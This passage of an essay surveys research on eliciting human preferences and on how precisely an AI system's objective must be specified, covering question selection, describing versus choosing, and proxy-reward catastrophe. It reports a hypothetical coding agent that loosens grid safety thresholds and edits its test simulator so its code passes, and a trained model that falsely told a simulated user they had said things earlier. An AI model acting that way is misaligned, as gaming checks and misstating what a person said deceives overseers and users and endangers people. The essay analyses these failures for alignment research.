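In the next round, the same question is worth only 0.21 bits, because the assistant now gives the same answer a 71% chance. A pair in which flat A is 3.7 steps cheaper and 2.1 steps darker is worth slightly more, at 0.22 bits, because the larger price difference makes the choice harder to predict for someone who probably cares more about light.

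In an example from Stanford's course, a simulated car learned its driver's preferences from chosen comparisons. It drove erratically at first, kept to its lane after 30 questions and avoided collisions after 70.

### Informative questions become hard to answer

The course also teaches a quicker way to score questions. For each pair, the assistant computes

log(1 + p(1 − p) × v),

where p is the chance, on its best estimate of the weights, that the person will choose the first option. The variance v measures how uncertain the assistant still is about the difference in utility between the two options. The factor p(1 − p) is greatest when p is 50%, which on its own would favour pairs of nearly identical flats. But v is tiny for such pairs. It is large when the flats differ a lot on features whose weights are still uncertain. A good question therefore offers a large trade-off, such as much cheaper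 against much brighter. The assistant's best estimate rates the two flats about equal, while the tenant, whose true weights differ from that estimate, probably has a clear preference.

As the assistant learns, v shrinks for every possible pair. A perfectly balanced question yields about 0.14 bits when the standard deviation of the utility difference is 1, but only about 0.002 bits when it has fallen to 0.1. By then the assistant can predict the answers to most questions, and the tenant has almost no preference on the rest. This is why information grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, even when they are well chosen.

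The choice of questions makes a large difference early on to the person answering. Bıyık and colleagues compared their mutual-information method for choosing questions with volume removal, an older method that can rate a question with identical options as ideal. They simulated 100 users in each of four robot tasks. In all four, the robot needed fewer questions with mutual information to match a user's preferences to a given degree, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially at the start.

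They then ran a study with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants found the mutual-information questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

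Letting people say that two options are about equal also helps. In the extended model of Bıyık and colleagues, a person notices a difference only if it is large enough. With their settings, someone given two equally good options answers "about equal" 46% of the time instead of guessing. The robot learns from this answer that the two utilities are close. In the simulations, the extra option reduced the number of wrong answers.

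Finding the best possible sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the robot chooses one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this method needs at most about 4.6 times as many questions as the best sequence to get 99% of the information that sequence would provide.

### When to stop asking

In the same paper, the robot permanently stops asking questions once no remaining question is worth the user's time. Jeon and Van Roy reach a different conclusion for an assistant that keeps acting for the same person indefinitely. In their model, the assistant repeatedly either acts or asks a question, and each question reduces the reward by one unit.

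If the assistant asks questions at a fixed interval, the losses from asking grow in proportion to time. If it asks only during a trial period, its losses can grow just as fast, because the wrong action may look best at the end of a trial of any length, and the assistant then repeats that action forever. Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, does no better. It never asks questions because asking is never the most rewarding action.

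Jeon and Van Roy recommend information-directed sampling, in which the assistant chooses actions by minimising the ratio of squared expected loss to information gained. They prove that total loss under this method grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step goes to zero. In their model, the number of questions has no upper limit, but the assistant asks them less and less often.

### Six goals for allocating hearts

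Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, and they instead asked people about the results of the whole system. They worked with clinical experts to choose six goals: years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for socially and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance hearts travel.

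Each question showed two profiles of the system side by side. In one example, option B offered 0.7 more years of life per heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

The first of the algorithm's two phases lasts up to 30 questions. The algorithm keeps the set of weights that fit all the answers so far and asks about a pair that cuts through the centre of that set. This works quickly at first but can stall before the weights are accurate enough.

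The second phase starts from a list of profiles that represents every possible direction, with millions of entries at the accuracy used in the study. The person's favourite among these profiles points in the same direction as her weights, so the algorithm can find her weights by finding her favourite. It draws a small random sample from the list and has her rank it through comparisons. It then removes every profile that her answers rule out as her favourite, and repeats until few are left. The expected number of questions in this phase has a guaranteed limit.

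In simulations with reliable answers, the combined method needed fewer questions than either phase alone and about as many as the algorithm of Ge and colleagues. When the simulated users made errors, the combined method's estimates were 30% more accurate than that algorithm's. At the highest noise level tested, its error stayed below 0.35, which corresponds to a match of about 0.94.

The 26 participants came from academic communities. They answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74, plus ten more that tested the result. These figures exclude people who gave up, which they did after about 8 questions.

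The target was a distance of 0.05 between the true and estimated vectors, both of length 1, which is a match of about 0.999. All six weights are positive, so the possible directions cover 1/64 of the sphere. Dividing that area by the area of a cap of radius 0.05 gives about 295,000 directions to tell apart, or 18.2 bits. If all three answers were equally likely, each would carry 1.58 bits and the minimum would be 12 questions. If nobody ever said "too close to call", the minimum would be 19. Zilberstein and colleagues prove a similar minimum, log₃ of a constant times (1/ε)^(d−1), but don't work out the constant. If it is 1, their formula gives 14. Participants therefore answered roughly two to three times as many questions as a perfect procedure would need with perfect answers.

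However, the learned weights predicted only 75.8% of their answers to the ten test questions, which compared random pairs. Leaving out the 12 answers of "too close to call" raises this to 80.0%. If we also count an answer as correct when the weights rate the chosen profile at most 0.1 below the other, the figure is 93.6%. Most of the errors were therefore on close calls, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

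An accuracy of 80% is hard to reconcile with a match of 0.999. At that match, the estimated and true weights would rank only a few per cent of random pairs differently. The participants must have answered inconsistently, or had preferences that aren't a weighted sum of the six goals, or made earlier mistakes that skewed the algorithm's estimate. The guarantee on the algorithm's accuracy assumes no such mistakes. If each of the 40 answers was right 80% of the time regardless of the question, the answers gave at most 11 bits of information in total, which in this setting allows a match of about 0.99 at best.

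Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the answers better than a weighted sum does. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. Three models, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-6 Luna and a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, received a participant's answers and explanations and predicted the ten test answers.

| Method | Accuracy on test questions |
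|---|---|
| Learned weights alone | 82.3% |
| Language model with answers and explanations | 64.6–73.1% |
| Language model that also received the learned weights | 72.3–79.2% |
| Learned weights for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6–77.7% |

None of the language models improved on the weights. But the test had only 130 questions, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers. At least two of the three models are small, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

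The researchers then averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a policy for allocating hearts to maximise the resulting utility. Years of life gained had the largest average weight, at 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list at 0.28. Distance had the smallest, at 0.04. They trained the policy on US records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation based on records from the rest of that year. It achieved 95% of the utility that a planner with perfect knowledge of future donors and patients could have achieved, compared with 66% for current US policy.

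Most of that improvement didn't depend on the comparisons. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life, without using anyone's weights, achieved 92%. The trained policy did better than current policy on every goal except distance, which participants cared about least, so it would have scored higher than current policy under almost any plausible set of weights. The 40 comparisons per person therefore mattered mainly for the last three percentage points. Those points reflect a trade-off in which the trained policy gained about 0.1 fewer years of life per heart than the simple policy but raised the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2%.

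## Is it cheaper to describe a preference or to choose among options?

A person can tell an assistant what she wants or choose from its suggestions. In the model of Dong and colleagues, a bit of information improves the match equally whether she conveys it by describing or by choosing, provided that the assistant makes good use of both, so she should use whichever takes less effort. Choosing alone soon becomes impractical, because the number of options she needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But people are not very good at describing what they want. In one experiment with lotteries, a language model predicted a participant's other choices as well from two of her choices as from the instructions she had written.

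### What a menu can do on its own

Suppose the tenant says nothing, the assistant shows her n flats drawn at random, and she picks her favourite. Dong and colleagues set the effort of choosing at log n, the information needed to single out one of n equally likely options, times an effort per nat. The effort of describing is the information her message gives the assistant (the quantity in Proposition 3) times a separate effort per nat.

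The chance that a random flat has a match of x or better is roughly (1 − x²)^(d/2), so the assistant has to show her about

n = (1 − x²)^(−d/2) flats.

For a match of 0.8, the formula gives about 2,100 flats in 15 dimensions and about 10²² in 100 dimensions. Picking one flat out of 2,100 conveys 11 bits, about as many as a description with a match of 0.8 needs. They agree because both depend on the fraction of the sphere that a cap of that size covers. The formula underestimates the number of flats needed when d is small. In 15 dimensions, the best of 2,100 random flats has an average match of about 0.76, and reaching 0.8 takes nearly 7,000.

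Dong and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to features the user hasn't mentioned. If each of those features can be low, medium or high, the assistant needs one option for every combination, or 243 options for five features.

They write the size of the menu as n = e^(αd), where α is the number of nats per dimension that the user conveys by choosing. To show that realistic menus can be small, they give an example with d = 15 and α = 0.15, where they say the best menu has 15 items. But their formula gives e^2.25, or 9 items after rounding down. A menu of 15 would need an α of 0.18. The slip doesn't affect their theorems.

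The assumption that effort grows with log n is harder to accept. A tenant who spends five seconds on each of 2,100 flats needs almost three hours to convey 11 bits. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling would change if effort were proportional to n, because large menus would then be worthwhile only if the effort per option fell exponentially with d. They also assume that the person choosing always recognises the best option, but people make mistakes when options are close in value.

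### When a mixture is best

Suppose the tenant first describes what she wants, and her description has a match of ρ with her true preference. If the assistant can make only one suggestion, it should suggest the flat that fits the description exactly, which also has a match of ρ with her preference. A generative model may instead sample from its posterior, picking each flat with the probability that it is her favourite. The sampled flat also has a match of ρ with the description, but it differs from the description in a different direction than her true preference does, so its average match with that preference is about ρ². If the description has a match of 0.8, the sampled flat has an average match of about 0.64.

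A longer menu partly offsets this problem, because she can ignore the bad samples. Dong and colleagues prove that with posterior sampling and many dimensions, relying on description alone is never best unless describing takes no effort or choosing takes a prohibitive amount. She should do some of each when describing takes little enough effort per nat compared with choosing. Once the effort of describing passes a certain threshold, she should only choose. This threshold is lower than the effort per nat of choosing, so she should sometimes only choose even though describing takes less effort per nat.

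With a limited number of dimensions, a single suggestion can still be best, because even a second option adds a fixed amount of effort. Dong and colleagues give the example of a long research report. Users don't want to read several versions, so they do better to write a careful request. Their example of the opposite extreme is window shopping, where people don't know what they want well enough to describe it.

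### Why a nat told equals a nat chosen

The case for mixing disappears if the assistant can adjust how closely its suggestions follow the description, which Dong and colleagues call tilting. The assistant chooses v, the match between each suggestion and the description. The rest of each suggestion points in a random perpendicular direction.

Let τ be the number of nats per dimension that the tenant conveys by describing. For large d, Proposition 3 gives 1 − ρ² = e^(−2τ), which is the share of her preference (in squared length) that her description leaves out. If she then chooses among e^(αd) suggestions, the best of them has a match of x = √(1 − e^(−2α)) with the part she left out. The match between her preference and that suggestion is

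vρ + √(1 − v²) × √(1 − ρ²) × x.

This is the dot product of two short lists, (v, √(1 − v²)) and (ρ, √(1 − ρ²) × x). The first list has length 1 whatever v is, so the product is greatest when both lists point the same way, and it then equals the length of the second list. That length is

√(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)x²) = √(1 − (1 − ρ²)e^(−2α)) = √(1 − e^(−2(τ + α))).

The result depends only on the sum τ + α, so a nat of information counts the same whether she conveys it by describing her preference or by choosing among options. She should therefore convey everything by whichever method is easier per nat, and she gains nothing by mixing the two.

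For example, suppose there are 15 dimensions and a person gives a description with a match of 0.6, which conveys 4.8 bits. If she then chooses from 75 suggestions, which conveys another 6.2 bits, the formula gives a final match of 0.8. Describing alone or choosing alone would also take 11 bits to reach that match. The best value of v, the suggestions' match with the description, is 0.75 here, whereas posterior samples would typically have a match of only 0.6. Dong and colleagues compare v to a language model's temperature, because it is the only number the designer can adjust.

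The remaining question is how many nats she should convey in total. Let s be the number of nats per dimension and c the price per nat of the cheaper channel, multiplied by d. She wants to maximise √(1 − e^(−2s)) − cs. Write z for e^(−2s), which is the share of her preference that the final option still misses. Setting the derivative to zero gives z/√(1 − z) = c, and solving for z gives equation (11) of Dong and colleagues:

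z = ½ × (√(c⁴ + 4c²) − c²).

At c = 0.58, a value Dong and colleagues use in one of their plots, z is 0.436 and the match is √0.564, or 0.75. In 15 dimensions, she conveys 9 bits. If the assistant instead made poorer use of her description by showing her a single posterior sample, at the same c, she would do best to send 13 bits and would still get a match of only 0.71. The value of 0.58 is only an illustration, since they did not measure how much effort it takes real people to convey a nat.

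### If the price per nat doesn't fall

Dong and colleagues keep c constant as d grows, which requires the effort per nat to fall in proportion to 1/d. It is not obvious why it would, since a sentence about the hundredth feature takes as long to write as one about the tenth. If the effort per nat stays the same, their formula implies that the best match falls as dimensions are added, though they do not state this result.

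With c = 0.58 in 15 dimensions, a nat is worth 0.039 of match to her. The table keeps that rate fixed.

| Dimensions | Best match | Bits she should convey |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

At this price, she should stop describing her preference when the precision κ of her message reaches about 26, regardless of the number of dimensions d. However, κ would have to grow in proportion to d to keep the match constant.

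Adding a short menu to a good description doesn't help much either when there are many dimensions. If a user's description gives a match of 0.75 and the assistant shows her ten suggestions instead of one, each varied from the description by the best amount, the match rises to about 0.80 in 15 dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions it rises by less than 0.001.

A person with a complicated preference may have good reason to leave most of it unsaid. She will say more only if describing it takes less effort, which happens when the assistant has prior knowledge that lets it fill in the rest.

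### An experiment on stating and showing

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people describe their preferences efficiently. Each of 267 American adults first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems, and they could look at their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new pairs. The agent's choices could determine their bonuses, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

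The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 her first 13 choices and another copy her instructions. They then counted how many of her new choices each copy predicted correctly.

| What the predictor received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Her choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
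| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| Her 13 choices, with a standard economic model in place of Claude | 75% |

Claude predicted answers more accurately from choices than from instructions. The gap is statistically clear (p < 0.001) but small, at three percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of 13. Still, Claude predicted 65% of answers correctly without any information about the person, and choices improved on that by nine points, compared with only six for instructions.

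Two choices were enough to match the written instructions when the lotteries in each pair were similar in value, but not when one was plainly better. Pairs designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory were also enough. For example, many people prefer a certain payment to an 80% chance of a larger one. If both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, many of the same people switch to the larger payment, which is inconsistent under standard theory.

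Participants who showed more of these inconsistencies were harder to predict. Each additional inconsistency lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for predictions from their instructions and 2.6 points for predictions from their choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these participants may have preferences with more dimensions, which they combine automatically when choosing but find hard to put into words.

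Written instructions seem able to convey what a participant's choices reveal, since instructions that Claude wrote from 13 choices worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were also much longer than the participants' own, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239. But Claude was summarising choices it had been given, so the result doesn't show that participants could have written such instructions by thinking about what they wanted.

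The better method also varied by participant. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two were equally good for the rest. Participants could not reliably tell which group they were in. Before seeing any results, they had to decide which copy of Claude should choose for them. Of those for whom one copy did better, only 56% picked that copy, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Of all participants, 82% picked the copy that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was wrong expectations rather than carelessness. Those who relied on their instructions believed that the instructions worked better, but on average their choices did.

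The results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, but the two models gave different weight to participants' instructions. When a participant's choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries and the model received both, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

The experiment favours choices over descriptions in two ways. Seven of the 13 new pairs were slightly altered versions of old ones, so earlier choices were unusually good evidence. Also, preferences over simple lotteries seem to have few dimensions that matter, since the economic model reached 75% by fitting little more than a person's attitude to risk. If a preference had hundreds of dimensions, two choices would reveal almost nothing about it, while a sentence such as "I work nights and sleep during the day" can shift an assistant's estimate of many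 weights at once.

### How many bits a minute of typing holds

The instructions in this experiment also show why estimates of how much information people can transmit are easy to misread. English text carries roughly one bit per character for a reader who can predict English well. Someone who types 60 words a minute produces about six characters a second, including spaces, and so transmits about six bits a second. A very fast typist transmits about twelve.

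If all of those bits were about her preferences, she could type the 18 bits needed for a match of 0.9 in 15 dimensions in three seconds, and the 1,200 bits needed for 1,000 dimensions in less than four minutes. Someone who takes ten seconds to choose between two options conveys at most 0.1 bits a second.

In the experiment, Claude predicted a participant's choices no better from her written instructions, which averaged about 240 bits of text, than from two answers that together held at most two bits. Most of the 240 bits specified her wording, and she could have given Claude the same information about herself in different words. Her answers were also easier for Claude to interpret, because each one applied directly to the kind of decision it had to predict.

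A transmission rate therefore depends on what the observer counts as a different message. Counting only the text gives six bits a second. Counting the exact timing of each keystroke as well would give many more, but few of the extra bits would concern the person's preferences about flats or lotteries. The rate also depends on the reader, because a reader who can guess the rest of a sentence gets no information from reading that part. The relevant figure for specifying preferences is the mutual information between what the person writes and what she wants. Typing speed sets an upper limit on this figure, but the limit can be a hundred times higher than the figure itself.

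### Letting the assistant ask

If people have trouble deciding what to write, an assistant can ask them questions. Language models do this poorly on their own. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) improves their questions by selecting them for expected information gain, the measure robotics researchers use to choose comparisons. At each turn, the language model proposes a varied set of hypotheses about what the person wants and discards any that conflict with earlier answers. It then drafts several questions and estimates how the person would answer each one if each hypothesis were true. The program uses these estimates to pick the most informative question.

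The researchers first tested the method on the game of 20 Questions, with a second language model giving the answers. With GPT-4o, the method raised the success rate from 45% to 93% for animals, from 45% to 86% for celebrities and from 34% to 64% for objects. Twenty yes/no answers are enough to distinguish about a million possibilities, so the original failures came from asking the wrong questions or not making use of earlier answers. The second problem was severe, since GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25% when the researchers stopped filtering out hypotheses that conflicted with earlier answers.

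In another test, the model asked a simulated user five multiple-choice questions about films and then recommended ten films. Choosing questions by expected information gain led to better recommendations than telling the model to ask something informative, but the improvement was smaller than in the animal-guessing game. Choosing the question whose answer was hardest to predict gave no improvement, because an unpredictable answer may be irrelevant. For example, the model can't predict a user's favourite ice cream, but knowing it wouldn't help the model learn her taste in films.

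Later work found that BED-LLM doesn't always help. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) compares it with an approach that needs less computation, which is to train the model in advance to ask informative questions. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, training raised the success rate for animals from 7.6% to 21.0%, while BED-LLM reached 19.2%. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the untrained model did worse on animals with BED-LLM than without it.

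Another approach uses other people's preferences to infer a new user's. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) considered 15 ways in which an answer might suit a user, such as its level of detail or its use of analogies. Each simulated user cared about only two to four of them, and the assistant could ask about five. If it picked those five at random, it would find on average a third of what mattered to the user. Their system first learns from complete profiles of other users which preferences tend to go together. It then picks the question that reveals most about the new user's whole profile, and infers the preferences it didn't ask about. Its answers scored 80.8% for fit with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by trial and error to ask questions. The system has only about 12,000 parameters, compared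 with 8 billion for that model, so most of the gain came from knowing how preferences are related.

These tests all used simulated users, which never get bored and can be misleading in other ways. When Bose and colleagues tried a more talkative simulated user, the trial-and-error model learned to claim that the user had said things earlier that they hadn't, and the simulated user accepted these claims, although a real person would probably have objected.

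There is a little evidence on whether people see the value of informative questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a graduate-level annotator judged which question in each of 200 pairs would better narrow down a set of possibilities. The annotator chose the question with the higher calculated information gain in 153 pairs (76.5%). This was only one person, and recognising a good question is different from wanting to answer it. In a survey for *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), American participants most often preferred the assistant to answer directly rather than ask a question. They were most open to questions when they had asked for advice or help with creative work.

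### What answering does to the person

Even good questions can make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat in Chicago. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed the answers. For the rest, it chose at random on those two points. Each participant handled three decisions, and in two of them the assistant's plan broke a requirement shown on the screen, such as a deadline.

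| | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, and were more willing to accept their plans. Some of that willingness was reasonable because the plans fit their preferences better, but a better fit doesn't make a missed deadline acceptable. Participants were also more likely to accept a flawed plan if the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for other topics), and they pointed out such mistakes less often.

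A correction is also information about what someone wants. If the tenant answers two questions with two possible answers each, the assistant gets at most two bits in total. If she then skims the plan and accepts it, she may never tell the assistant that the plan misses her deadline.

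## How exact must the specification be for a highly capable system?

How exact the specification must be depends on whether the outcomes a system can bring about have related values. If the values all come from the same few features, a system with ten times the reach needs about 3.3 more bits per feature. If every outcome has its own value, the designer has to prepare for each situation separately, which can take millions of bits or far more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports the larger figure, arguing that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause a catastrophe, and that no practical amount of information would make the objective good enough.

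### An imperfect objective and a capable optimiser

In this model, a designer has a true reward function that gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. She can't write it down exactly, so the system works from a proxy reward. The proxy might be hand-written code, a neural network trained on people's comparisons, or a mixture of the two. The system then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy, or course of action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

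Both rewards depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. A designer can use one to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find it, whereas training a system to copy human actions would require someone who could demonstrate how. But by using a consequentialist objective, she gives up direct control over the system's methods.

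One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. This increases both its proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer can forbid both tricks once she has seen them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

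The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The contemporary value is the highest expected true reward that a policy can achieve if it is chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an agent that made random changes to the grid's software would rarely get one accepted, so the grid would run much as before. The primordial value is the highest expected true reward that a capable system achieves when it optimises a reward function unrelated to the true one. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where this is close to zero because the system rearranges the world to suit that unrelated function. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call any performance below it catastrophic, so a catastrophic system does worse than the best policy chosen without information.

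### The minimum number of bits

Theorem 1 gives the least mutual information between true reward and proxy that keeps the system at or above the threshold:

information ≥ D(threshold ‖ baseline) / (highest expected attainability).

The numerator is the KL divergence between two coins, one whose probability of heads is the threshold and one whose probability of heads is the baseline. The baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward in that case. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a system that knows its environment can produce that outcome. The formula averages attainability over all the environments the system might face, then takes the outcome with the highest average.

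Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01. The numerator is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits.

If no outcome has an expected attainability above one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits. By the data-processing rule, a fixed-length message must be at least this long, whatever method turns it into a proxy.

A designer could easily supply 2.3 million bits, which is only about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. They add that a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

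The terabyte figure is the weaker part of this estimate. The numerator grows with the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be much less than the information needed to describe that outcome in full. If one record in a million is safe, finding a safe one takes about 20 bits, however long the records are. Finding one takes terabytes only if safe records are so rare that almost every bit in them matters.

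### Why the cost multiplies

Marklund and colleagues prove a simplified version that shows where the large multiplier comes from. In this version, each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, all independently. Safe outcomes have a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0. The designer must choose the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable.

We can sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, then pick one group at random and make only its outcomes attainable. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, so the problem is unchanged. The system will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group will be picked, so to reach a value of 0.5, she needs a safe outcome to have the highest proxy reward in half the groups.

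With a proxy that carries no information, the top outcome in any group is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% in one group takes at least 2.3 bits of information about that group's rewards. The rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another, and a million groups need at least 2.3 million bits. Aiming for a higher success rate in some groups than in others can't reduce this total, because the divergence is a convex function of the success rate.

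The minimum is close to what would be enough. If the designer lists about 693,000 safe outcomes, there is a 50% chance that at least one is attainable. She can identify each by its distance from the previous one on the list, which takes 8.1 bits on average, or 5.6 million bits in total.

The multiplier comes from the designer's uncertainty about what will be attainable, so a more powerful system doesn't always need more bits. If the system could produce any outcome, attainability would be 1 and the minimum would fall to 2.3 bits, because one safe outcome would be enough. Capability is dangerous in this model because a capable system finds the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward, even if nobody would have reached it by accident.

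Marklund and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that optimising an arbitrary objective is much worse than acting blindly. They support this with examples, such as an untrained humanoid robot that merely falls over. When rewards are independent across outcomes, this difference can exist only if the environment contains information about what the designer wants. Otherwise, the outcomes of blind behaviour would be no better on average than any others. For example, a power grid keeps working by default because engineers built it to work. A system that knows its environment completely could learn something about what people want from such facts, but the system in the model can't use that information because its proxy is already fixed.

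### When similar outcomes have similar values

Under the independence assumption, learning that a blackout in Leeds is bad gives the system no information about a blackout in York. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and different cells have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that it uses the attainability of a cell, which is the highest probability with which the system can bring about an outcome in that cell.

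This change can make the minimum tiny. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Then each cell has a 63% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

Marklund and colleagues keep the large figure by assuming that the environment is deterministic and that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. They describe this as an extreme form of the natural expectation that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. The outcomes in a cell have to be attainable or unattainable together. Equal probabilities aren't enough, since the example that gave 3.7 bits had them too.

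A single constraint sometimes rules out all similar outcomes. If a grid can't generate enough electricity for every home on a winter evening, then every outcome in which all homes have power is impossible. Two similar flats on the same street, by contrast, may each have a 10% chance of being vacant, but a tenant who can't get one may well get the other.

A single fallback that works in most environments also makes the minimum small, because the formula uses the most attainable cell. If the system can leave things roughly as they are in 90% of environments, and the outcomes of doing so form one cell, the minimum is 2.6 bits. The theorem then allows for a few bits being enough, but doesn't prove that they are.

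### One dimension per outcome

The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of preference dimensions, d. If rewards are independent, every outcome is its own dimension, so d equals the number of outcomes. Similarly, Nayebi's bound becomes astronomically large only when each state of the world has a separate objective.

When preferences depend on a few features that outcomes share, each answer gives information about many outcomes. If a tenant reveals how much she cares about light, her assistant can better estimate how much she would like any flat in the city, including those not yet built.

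This leads to a guarantee that doesn't require the designer to predict what will be attainable. Let w be the true preference vector and v the one the system acts on, both of length 1. Suppose every available option has features within a distance R of the average, so that R measures the system's reach. Let x be the best available option and y the one the system picks. Since the system rates y at least as highly as x, v·(x − y) is at most zero. The loss in true utility is therefore

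w·(x − y) ≤ (w − v)·(x − y) ≤ 2R × (length of w − v).

At a match of 0.9, the length of w − v is 0.45 and the loss can be as large as 0.89R, which is a weak guarantee. At a match of 0.999, the loss is at most 0.09R, and reaching that match in 15 dimensions takes at least 63 bits. If the system's reach grows tenfold, the designer can keep the same limit on the loss by making the error in the vector ten times smaller, which takes about 47 more bits in 15 dimensions. A more capable system needs a more exact specification, but the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of its reach.

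Preferences over flats, films and the results of a transplant system seem closer to this structured case. Few preferences are independent across outcomes. If someone wants to keep 50 of her 2,000 family photographs, her preferences may be nearly independent, although she probably still prefers photographs with people in them. Her reasons for keeping one photograph often have little to do with her reasons for keeping another, so the assistant has to ask about nearly every photograph.

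Preferences about passwords and computer programs are simple, even though changing a single character can turn success into failure. People want the door to open and the program to run. The irregularity is in the environment, which the system in the model of Marklund and colleagues already knows, so nobody has to tell it which characters matter. Legal and moral rules with many exceptions are somewhere in between, because a short rule settles most cases and each exception takes additional bits.

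The guarantee for structured preferences holds only if the list of features is complete. A highly capable system can do a lot of damage by changing a feature that nobody listed.

### Attributes missing from the proxy

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with limited resources in which a person cares about L attributes but the proxy covers only J of them. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete proxy indefinitely leads to arbitrarily low utility.

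A small example shows why the result needs conditions. A landlord has £12,000 to divide between a new kitchen and fire safety, and asks a system to plan the work. The tenant's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two budgets, in thousands of pounds. The proxy depends only on the kitchen budget.

| Kitchen | Fire safety | Tenant's utility |
|---|---|---|
| £6,000 | £6,000 | 3.6 |
| £11,000 | £1,000 | 2.4 |
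| £11,999 | £1 | −4.4 |

As the system moves the last of the budget into the kitchen, the tenant's utility falls without limit. If utility were a sum of square roots instead, moving the whole budget would lower it only from 4.9 to 3.5. If fire safety had its own budget, optimising the kitchen would do no harm. In this example, the damage depends on whether the missing attribute competes for the same resources and on how bad it is to have none of it.

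The missing attribute doesn't need an exact weight. Suppose the designer adds fire safety to the proxy but gives it only a tenth of the correct weight. The system then spends £1,091 on it, and the tenant's utility is 2.5. That is lower than it could be, but her loss is no longer unlimited. Here too, rough values for all the weights may be more useful than exact values for a few, but the designer still has to think of the attributes.

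Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that two changes to the model can improve the results. The designer can use a reward function that refers to the full state of the world, or update the proxy over time.

### Specifying the objective as the system learns

Marklund and colleagues likewise see continued learning as a promising way to reduce risk without limiting what a system can do. Their theorems cover only the case where a designer specifies the proxy once, before the system learns about its environment. If she could update the proxy, she could respond to the system's behavior, and the system could ask her about outcomes it was unsure of. The system might also learn what she wants directly from the environment.

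In the simplified version with a million groups, the designer needed 5.6 million bits to list enough safe outcomes in advance. If she first learned which outcomes were attainable, she could name the first safe one among them in about 8 bits.

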